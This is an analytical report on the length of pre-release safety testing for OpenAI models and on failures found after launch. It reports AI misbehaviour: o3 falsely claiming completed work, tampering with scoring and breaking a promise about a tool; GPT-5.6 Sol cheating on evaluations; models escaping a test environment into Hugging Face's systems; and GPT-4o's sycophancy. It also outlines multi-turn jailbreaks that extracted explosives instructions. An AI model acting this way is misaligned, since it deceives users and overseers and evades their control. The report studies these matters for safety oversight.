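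OpenAI was already using the lower number around the launch. Its 7 August announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), mentions 5,000 hours in the paragraph on biological risk. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* says a spokesperson gave about 5,000 hours for the red teaming in the system card. In September, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns that tested its biological safeguards.

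The 9,000 figure may have been a mistake that OpenAI corrected. Or it may have covered every subject, and the 5,000 figure only biology. In that case, the card now understates the work, because it applies the lower figure to "all" campaigns. The spokesperson's statement fits the first explanation better, and the two OpenAI posts fit the second. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change.

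The difference affects any comparison with o3, for which OpenAI reported about a thousand hours of red teaming on biological risks. That work had grown fivefold in four months if all 5,000 hours were on biology, but the growth could have been much smaller if the hours covered all areas of testing. A total of 5,000 hours averages 12.5 hours per tester, and 9,000 averages 22.5, so either amounts to less than three full working days per person.

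### Did later models get as long?

GPT-5's longer window did not become the norm, judging by the few durations that anyone has published since.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work; access four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated |

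METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how little of a two-week window may go to the final model. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. It learned on 11 November that the second was the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR collected the report's main results after the warning about the bug, so it did most of its evaluation of the final model in a few days.

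The shorter test was easier to justify because METR had already concluded that a modest improvement on GPT-5 would be low-risk, so it mainly needed to check that the new model was a modest improvement. METR estimated the new model's time horizon at two hours and 42 minutes, in line with the trend. But it reviewed only 81 runs with visible reasoning, compared with 789 for GPT-5, and it left out the risk that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which it had assessed for GPT-5. It said a convincing assessment of that risk might require much deeper collaboration with the developer.

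SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, according to miclchen, and OpenAI released the model on 23 April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also mentions feedback from nearly 200 partners who used the model before release, but they were trying it on their own work, not searching for dangers. SecureBio's eight days aren't directly comparable with METR's three weeks on GPT-5, since the two groups run different tests.

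Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify that the final configuration of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards worked. OpenAI said its outside red teaming had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified serious jailbreak, but the public had only the company's account of how the final version performed.

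With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had better access than before, including the final checkpoint, a version without the usual restrictions and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its software for outside assessors, the kind of information METR had lacked with o1. METR still could not produce a reliable measurement, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on test scores OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of others.

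According to the list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR published no evaluation report on GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and the list's latest entry is from later that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how Astra models had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, then went through a period of restricted use before becoming more widely available inside the company. This partly meets METR's objection that testing GPT-5 four weeks before its release was already too late for the risks inside OpenAI.

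## Does less time mean weaker testing?

Seven of OpenAI's launches between GPT-4 and GPT-5 have at least one published testing time. GPT-4.1 is missing from the table because nobody gave a figure for it.

| Model | Released | Period measured | Length | Source | Final version tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | End of main training to release | "Six months" (over seven by the dates) | OpenAI | By staff, near the end |
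| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Staff's adversarial tests of the launch version | One day | OpenAI | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside red teaming before release | About ten weeks | OpenAI | Unclear |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Final Preparedness evaluations | About a week | Washington Post | Yes |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Outside red teaming | About six weeks | OpenAI | Unclear |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR's access | Six days | miclchen | Apparently |
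| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Outside red teaming | About two months | OpenAI | Unclear |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR's access | Seven days | OpenAI | No |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | METR's work | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI; METR | No |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Some testers' access | Under a week | Financial Times | Unclear |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR's first access to release | Four weeks | miclchen | Not stated |
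| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR's work | Three weeks | OpenAI; METR | Not stated |

No later model has a figure equivalent to GPT-4's six months. That figure covers the time from the end of the main training run to release, while the later ones measure how long a particular group of testers had to test the model.

The METR rows are the easiest to compare because the same evaluator did a similar job each time. METR had the least time with o1-preview and GPT-4.5 and the most with GPT-5. The comparison is still rough because the six days counted for o1-preview exclude METR's work on an earlier version.

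The figures for outside red teaming of GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 are also comparable, and they do not fall steadily. The two figures for staff testing of a launch version can't be compared because the tests were of different kinds.

None of these comparisons shows testing time falling from months to days. The Financial Times's figure for o3 might reflect such a fall, but there is no earlier figure for the same testers to compare it with.

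### When a short test can be enough

OpenAI defends shorter testing mainly by arguing that more of it is now automated. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the slower "Deep Dives" check the automated tests by "validating the scalable evaluations' findings", according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

This division of labour makes sense when the automated result is clear, as it was when GPT-4o failed every attempt at the full autonomy tasks. Automated scores are much less useful near a threshold, where a small error in the test can change the conclusion. OpenAI described both o3 and GPT-5 as "on the cusp" of High in biology, so under its own framework, those launches most needed slow methods.

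The framework also gives outsiders little means of checking the automated results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores it 25% for third-party replication, because OpenAI does not explicitly commit to having anyone repeat its evaluations unless the Safety Advisory Group requests this in a Deep Dive.

European regulators draw a similar line between quick and thorough tests. Under the code of practice in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, at chosen points throughout a model's life. These don't have to meet the code's detailed standards for rigour. But before putting a model on the market, the developer must complete a full assessment that does meet them, although it may reuse any earlier parts that still apply.

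Adding testers can also shorten the testing period without reducing the amount of work. Nineteen biologists tested GPT-5's safeguards in ten days, and the same work would have taken one person more than nine weeks at 40 hours a week.

Staff can also spread tests over a model's training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, so that the last round only has to confirm a trend. If the final checkpoint scores about as well as earlier results suggested, a week may be enough. If it scores far higher, as the final o1-preview did on professional-level hacking puzzles, the team needs time to find out why.

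Evaluators also save time by reusing tasks, software and human comparison scores from one model to the next. This works best when the new model resembles the old one, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resembled GPT-5.

The European code has a formal version of this argument. A developer may skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

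- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially add to the risk.
- Nothing else the developer knows about the model suggests that the risk has materially increased.

o3 could not have met the second condition for cyberattacks with GPT-4.5 as its reference, since it was far better at the hacking puzzles. A run of small steps can also add up to a large one. The code limits this by requiring that the reference model either went through the full assessment or came out before the code did.

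A developer can save outsiders' time by asking them to check its methods rather than repeat its experiments. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models. Staff had trained the models further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside groups had the equipment to do the same, so OpenAI sent assessors its results and a description of its methods, and changed the final training in response to their recommendations. The review needed fewer resources than a second set of experiments, but it still took several weeks.

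### What testers cannot do in a week

The case for longer testing windows is based largely on what evaluators report having to leave out of short ones. Charnock and colleagues argue in their paper on evaluator access that outside testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They have time for basic prompting, public benchmarks and existing red-teaming methods, but usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the particular model or rerun tests that failed. With longer access they can do these things and repeat each test often enough to separate a real change from chance.

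The paper surveys published practice and proposals, so it does not measure how much more evaluators find in six weeks than in two. It also assumes that staffing stays the same, so that more days mean more hours of expert work. Part of the criticism would not apply to a company that doubled the number of testers and halved the testing time.

Testing in parallel would not remove the need for time in elicitation, because evaluators need the results of one round of fixes before they can plan the next, as METR did with o1. Two teams could try different scaffolds at the same time, but each would still have to finish its second round before starting its third.

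A short testing period can end without a result if testers need to develop new experiments. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave Apollo Research a checkpoint of its model Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, and a second checkpoint two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop and decided not to issue a formal assessment, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with the same model. Apollo's decision was more informative than a confident verdict based on unsuitable tests would have been, but Anthropic released the model without the assessment.

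Some tests with people have a minimum length. To find out whether GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions lasted, researchers had to wait a week and ask them again. Recruiting twice as many participants would have made the result more precise but wouldn't have shortened the wait. Laboratory studies have similar limits, since cells and chemical reactions take time regardless of the launch date.

Adding people speeds up expert review only to a point. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to work through their own biological scenarios with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. The specialists then scored how useful the answers would be to a novice and to an expert. Many specialists can do this at once, but each has to follow a scenario from start to finish and decide whether the advice would work, and the number of people qualified to judge that is limited.

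More time can also help a company. Charnock and colleagues point out that repeated tests reduce false alarms, in which evaluators overestimate a danger. The disputed high scores for GPT-4o's persuasiveness may have been a false alarm.

Finally, fixing the faults that testers find takes time. The company has to understand the fault, change the model or its safeguards, and check that the change worked without causing a new problem. OpenAI and the UK institute repeated this cycle for months with GPT-5's biological safeguards.

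Testers can lack information as well as time. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites METR's complaint that it had "limited access to information" about o3. Another three weeks of testing would have done little to fix that. OpenAI was more open about GPT-5, which helped a good deal.

### An illustration: the flaw that takes 60 days to find

A simple calculation shows how much the length of a test could matter. Suppose a model has a flaw that one team would take 60 days to find on average. The team is equally likely to find it on any day, so each day brings about a one-in-sixty chance. The probability that the team has found the flaw after t days is then

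1 − e^(−t/60)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. The second term is the chance that the team has missed the flaw every day so far, which shrinks as the days pass.

The 60 days are an assumption, modeled on the GPT-4 tester's account of a dangerous capability that came to light only after two months. The first three windows match published figures for METR, and the last is roughly OpenAI's six months for GPT-4. The table also includes an easy flaw that takes three days to find on average. The last column gives the chance of finding the hard flaw early enough to repair it and retest the model before launch, assuming that the repair and retest together take ten days.

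| Length of test | Easy flaw found | Hard flaw found | Hard flaw found in time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 90% | 11% | 0% |
| 15 days | 99% | 22% | 8% |
| 28 days | Over 99% | 37% | 26% |
| 180 days | Over 99% | 95% | 94% |

Testing for more than two weeks adds almost nothing to the chance of finding the easy flaw. Four weeks of testing are more than three times as likely as one week to find the hard flaw, but will still probably miss it. This agrees with Charnock and colleagues' view that short testing windows reveal mostly obvious problems.

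It also means a short test can be misleading even when it finds a flaw. If a model had ten separate flaws of the hard kind, a team would have a 69% chance of finding at least one in a week, but on average it would find only about one of the ten. The company could fix that one and truthfully report that outside testing had improved the model, while the other nine remained.

More effort can make up for a shorter window. Eight teams working independently for seven days would have a 61% chance of finding the hard flaw, compared with 11% for a single team. They would also be more likely to find it than one team working for four weeks.

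That result depends on the work being divisible among teams. Suppose each team needs four days to connect its software and learn how the model behaves before it can look for flaws. Eight teams with a week each then have three useful days apiece, or 24 in all, and their chance of finding the flaw falls to 33%. One team with four weeks also has 24 useful days and the same 33% chance, with half as many days of labour. Eight teams that all ran the same list of prompts would do worse, because they would mostly find the same things.

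A developer that gives evaluators working software and documentation on the first day could therefore shorten a test without weakening it much. OpenAI later wrote a guide to its software for outside assessors, which may have helped them more than an extra day or two of access.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that testers find problems at a constant rate. Testers learn with practice, so their second week may be more productive than their first. If so, a short window is worse than the table suggests. But they may also run out of ideas, in which case extra weeks add less. Nobody has published the discovery dates that would show which effect is stronger. If evaluators recorded when they found each serious problem, a company could see whether discoveries were slowing when the test ended.

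### Twenty business days

The best-known outside standard for testing time is in Appendix 3.4 of the European code. It requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors, run the tests and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the method is. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.

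The 20 days are therefore a guideline that allows exceptions. Charnock and colleagues at one point say the code "requires" them, which is stronger than the code's wording. Under that wording, a company could defend a shorter test when using a familiar method to test for a familiar risk, but it would have difficulty defending five days as its normal practice.

The same guideline applies to internal and outside evaluators. The code generally requires outside evaluation unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", as described above, or the company searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators, for instance after leaving a public call open for 20 business days. This second 20-day period is for recruiting evaluators and is unrelated to the length of a test.

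Time is only one of the things evaluators should get under the code. They should also get adequate access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, as well as relevant information, computing power and engineering support.

Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI signed it in 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company that follows the code is complying with the European Union's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in another way.

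METR's access can be converted into business days:

| Model | METR's access | Business days |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3 to 9 September 2024 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Seven days in early 2025 | About 5 |
| o3 | 15 days or three weeks in spring 2025 | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | 10 July to 6 August 2025 | 20 |

Only GPT-5 reaches the European figure, and it does so only if METR kept its access until the day before the release.

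OpenAI's later launches have not consistently met the guideline either. METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran for nine weekdays from the first checkpoint to its preliminary findings, and SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 ran for six. METR's shorter test might be acceptable under the code because the model was a small step from GPT-5. SecureBio tested one area of risk, and other evaluators may have had longer.

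Other companies have given outside testers no more time than OpenAI has. According to figures that miclchen collected, METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, and the UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic described the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as having "very rapid turnaround". Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. OpenAI's short testing periods were therefore common in the industry, but that doesn't show whether they were long enough.

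AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, gives the same minimum for a narrower set of cases. As quoted by miclchen, it says at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems". By that test, the case for a long window was strongest for o1-preview, OpenAI's first release of a model trained to reason at length. METR's week with GPT-4.5 is easier to justify, because GPT-4.5 was a larger version of a familiar kind of model.

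A long testing window also has drawbacks. Company staff have to supervise it, and it can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, so evaluators could spend a month on a version that the public never uses. A rule that counted only days would encourage companies to hand over an early checkpoint so that the testing period starts sooner.

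American rules set no minimum testing time. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, as judged by the director of the National Security Agency. Developers could provide access for "up to 30 days" before they release a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

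The longest period in the American order is 30 days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so it is about the same as the shortest period in the European guideline. A company that gave the government one day would still be within the order's limit. The order also rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The details may be in the scheme itself. Officials completed it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

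State laws and a bill in Congress deal with how often outsiders should check a company and who is qualified to do it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. SB 813, a California law passed in September 2026, lets the state certify independent evaluators but does not oblige developers to use them. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months. The paper's summaries mention no minimum length for a test. California's earlier law on advanced models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, but it does not set a minimum test length.

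A yearly audit would also be a poor substitute for testing a particular model. OpenAI released seven of the models or model families covered here within 15 months, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. An auditor could check whether the company had followed its own procedures, but most of those models would have reached the public before the next audit. Kalkar and colleagues argue that each finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators examined, and that a new version needs a new review.

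*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the fixed testing window with independent evaluators who work inside the company continuously. They would have access similar to that of the company's own safety staff and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would not have to set up from scratch for each launch, and they could follow a model through its training and retest a fault after the company said it had fixed it.

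The first attempts were short. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

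## Which problems appeared only after release, and would longer testing have found them?

When a problem appears after release, it is sometimes possible to work out what the testers tried and why they missed it. Such cases only partly show whether longer testing would help, because most of the faults that OpenAI fixed before launch are not public. A later analysis found GPT-4o too persuasive, which may be a problem that testers missed, but OpenAI blamed the result on a flawed test. Four other cases are better documented.

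| Problem | Release | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT-4o update flattered users | 24–25 April 2025 | Within days |
| o3 made false claims about its own actions | 16 April 2025 | Around the launch |
| Outsiders got past GPT-5's safeguards | 7 August 2025 | Within a day |
| Safeguards weakened in long conversations | 13 May 2024, for GPT-4o | By 26 August 2025, when OpenAI described the problem |

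### The update that flattered users

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The one it rolled out on 24 and 25 April made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the changes to training. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone.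 OpenAI's early view was that, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, and safety tests that focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. Its own experts also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them.

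The automated results generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the good scores against a few people's unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its first account had not mentioned the experts' doubts.

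Running the same tests for longer would probably not have helped. A longer A/B test would have collected more approving ratings and strengthened the case for releasing the update. A trial lasting months might have shown people tiring of the flattery, but OpenAI was not measuring the right signals to show what was wrong.

A different test would very likely have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy. By August, OpenAI had a fixed set of realistic messages that might draw a flattering answer, and it scored the replies for sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card gives scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, so some of the improvement may come from training towards the measure. An early comparison on real traffic is more convincing. Sycophantic replies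 were 69% less common from the fast model than from GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday real use had made it clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the update was in use for up to five days.

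Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some releases early and give direct feedback, but it did not promise a longer testing period.

The episode also shows a gap in the debate about testing windows, which concentrates on new models rather than updates to existing ones. OpenAI had expected this update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance, yet it reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company concluded that it should not treat any launch as small.

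### o3's false accounts of its own work

Around the launch of o3, the research group Transluce reported that the model made false claims about actions it had taken. OpenAI later acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that o3 sometimes reported work it had not done, said it had completed unfinished tasks, or made up past experiences.

Before the release, OpenAI tested o3 for invented facts using two sets of questions with known answers. On the set about people, o3 gave false information 33% of the time, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more incorrect ones, and that the cause needed further research. These scores were a warning, but questions about public figures do not test whether a model will falsely claim to have run a program.

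Outside testers had come closer to identifying the problem. METR had caught o3 tampering with the scoring of its tasks. To get administrator rights in one of Apollo's tests, o3 had to promise not to use a particular tool. It made the promise, then used the tool anyway. In the system card published at launch, OpenAI passed on a warning that everyday users should know about such gaps between the models' statements and their actions. So testers had seen examples of the problem before release, but had not measured how often it happened in ordinary work.

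OpenAI built that measurement for GPT-5, by giving models tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and counting how often they pretended otherwise.

| Test | o3 deceived | GPT-5's reasoning model deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model cannot remove | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

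None of these tests needs months. For the last one, OpenAI took an existing set of questions about images and removed the images. The fault shows up in 87% of attempts, so anyone who thought of trying this would notice it within an hour, but a team that didn't think of it could miss the fault however long it tested.

The rates were much lower in conversations meant to represent real use, where a monitoring program that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These figures are approximate because, on a separate set of conversations, 19% of the program's flags were false alarms and it missed 16% of the deceptive cases. Some of the deception was minor.

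At that rate, a tester who read 100 typical o3 responses would come across about five deceptive ones. Noticing them is harder, because a false claim such as "I ran the code and it works" looks the same as a true one. The tester has to compare the claim with a record of what the model did. Faster launches leave less time for these checks, so a longer test could have helped somewhat here.

The fault took longer to repair than to find. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for reporting that it could not finish them. GPT-5 was then less deceptive than o3 on ten of the eleven kinds of coding obstacle. OpenAI would have had to postpone o3's launch to train it the same way, a bigger decision than giving testers another week.

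### Attacks on GPT-5

SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers said they had broken through GPT-5's safeguards within a day of its release and obtained detailed instructions for making explosives. One of them, the security firm NeuralTrust, built up a misleading context inside a story over several messages, without ever making an openly harmful request. NeuralTrust argued that filters that check single messages for bad words or bad intentions would not be enough to stop this method.

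Another firm, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the default version of GPT-5. According to CyberScoop, the model scored 2.4% for security, 13.6% for safety and 1.7% for what SPLX calls business alignment. Ante Gojsalic, the firm's co-founder, called the results "terrible" and said that some open-source models did as well or better.

Both firms work in AI security, so an alarming result is good publicity for them. SPLX's scores also need careful reading, because its business measure includes whether a model refuses tasks outside its assigned role, and a default model without a customer's instructions has hardly any role. The scores improved a great deal once SPLX added protective instructions. The explosives results are harder to dismiss, because the model should have refused to give that information to anyone.

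Microsoft had reached almost the opposite conclusion. Its red team found that GPT-5's reasoning model had one of the strongest safety records of any OpenAI model. But Microsoft's more detailed findings, which OpenAI summarised in the system card, partly agree with the firms' reports. The model was highly resistant to generic single-message attacks, but tailored attacks over several messages "may occasionally succeed". Microsoft thought these took a lot of effort and usually produced only moderately harmful answers. The speed of the successful attacks suggests that they took less effort than Microsoft thought, although attackers who already have a working technique need much less effort than those who start from nothing.

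When CyberScoop asked about SPLX's results, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to StrongReject, an academic test. OpenAI's version inserts forbidden requests into known jailbreaks and checks whether the model's answer is safe. GPT-5's reasoning model gave safe answers at least 99.5% of the time in each of four categories, and the fast model did so between 93% and 98% of the time. Those are good scores against known attacks, but they don't show much about how the models handle an attacker who adapts to each reply. OpenAI also had a newer test with long conversations, but it had modelled them on ordinary use.

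NeuralTrust's technique was also known before the launch, since researchers had identified it two months earlier, in June. CyberScoop reported that many of the weaknesses outsiders found were ones developers had already patched in older models. A team could have checked for both without a longer testing period, by keeping an up-to-date collection of attacks and running it on the final version.

More testing time would have reduced the number of successful attacks but not eliminated them. Outside testers had reported jailbreaks before the launch, and OpenAI was still patching one of them when it published the system card. For biological weapons, OpenAI relied on monitoring programs to block dangerous answers when the model's own training failed. The system card does not describe equivalent monitors for explosives, so the model's training probably mattered more there. Adding another layer of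 protection might have helped more than another month of testing.

### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI wrote that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. It also said that the programs meant to block harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious the content was.

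OpenAI's standard test of forbidden requests was poorly suited to finding failures in long conversations. In April 2025, o1, o3 and o4-mini all scored 100% on its two self-harm categories. OpenAI later introduced a harder set, which it described as "highly multiturn", unlike the standard one. The 100% scores are for reasoning models, not GPT-4o, but they show how a model can get a perfect score on a test of brief exchanges that doesn't measure failures in long ones.

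By August 2024, OpenAI had seen early users talk to GPT-4o as if they had a bond with it. Microsoft found that GPT-5 should get better at recognising distress, which matched OpenAI's own tests of earlier models. In a separate post, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had, in rare cases, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

The argument for longer testing is stronger here than in the other three cases, because some people talk to ChatGPT for months and a human tester can't reproduce that in a week. However, a program that simulates a user can exchange hundreds of messages with the model in a few hours. By February 2026, OpenAI was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). Such tests might still miss how a real person changes over months of use.

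OpenAI's own measurements of the improvements it made after release suggest that much of the problem was fixable. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI later gave the model short safety summaries so that it would take earlier warning signs into account when a user wrote something ambiguous. It reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases with GPT-5.5 Instant.

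### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

On the day OpenAI published its August post, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Their teenage son Adam, who had used GPT-4o, had died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. His death came two weeks before the flattering update, so the update played no part in it. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them.

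They also allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only seven days, according to *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen's Death, Parents Allege*, an article in the Daily Citizen, which belongs to the Christian campaign group Focus on the Family. The parents say OpenAI had planned to release the model late in 2024, but Altman moved the launch up to 13 May to get ahead of Google. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

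The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), both from June, also allege that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week. Their wording is nearly identical, and both quote an employee from the Washington Post's 2024 report, so on this point they repeat earlier evidence and do not independently confirm it.

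In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that Adam's use of ChatGPT was unauthorised because its terms exclude people under 18 and conversations about suicide or self-harm, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The company also said that users accept the risk of using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Edelson called the response disturbing and said OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it released GPT-4o without full testing.

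Either side can cite the 100 referrals. They suggest that the safeguard often worked, but they do not show whether the model also gave harmful answers. OpenAI's own account of long conversations describes a model that gives the right advice at first and a harmful answer later.

The claim about testing time is true only of the final Preparedness evaluations, which took about a week. Outside red teamers had about ten weeks before the launch. The allegation is also only weakly linked to the harm. The evaluations that OpenAI squeezed into that week dealt with cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and another month of them would not have required anyone to spend hours talking to GPT-4o as a suicidal teenager would. The plaintiffs could reasonably reply that a company under less pressure might have broadened its tests, and internal documents could show whether anybody proposed that.

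The court has not yet decided these cases. It joined several of them into one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco on 3 February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families. That month, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances. By 1 December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest suit it described concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default model eight months earlier, so the testing of GPT-4o may have little bearing on his case.

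A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families mainly allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, while OpenAI argues that it provides a service, so the stricter rules for products do not apply. The answer affects how much the testing week matters, because strict liability depends mainly on whether a product was defective, however carefully its maker tested it, whereas negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

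State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports eight suits they announced on 14 October, including those from Arizona and West Virginia. Many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta.

### Rare failures and large numbers

Some failures are so rare that testers are unlikely to see them by chance. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, 400 testers who hold 25 ordinary conversations each have about a 10% chance of seeing the failure even once. Doubling the length of the test raises this to about 18%. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week after release, the failure happens about 5,000 times a week.

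Testers who know where to look need far fewer conversations, and perhaps only a few days. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 is a very long one with someone in distress, and the failure occurs in one in 50 of those and nowhere else. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but a team that simulated 100 such conversations would have an 87% chance of finding the failure. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that large-scale use is valuable mainly because it shows testers which situations to imitate.

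OpenAI says it recognised in 2025 how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had not seen as much a year earlier. That is a fair point about how much use had changed, but it is a weaker excuse for the missing tests, given what early users had said to GPT-4o in 2024.

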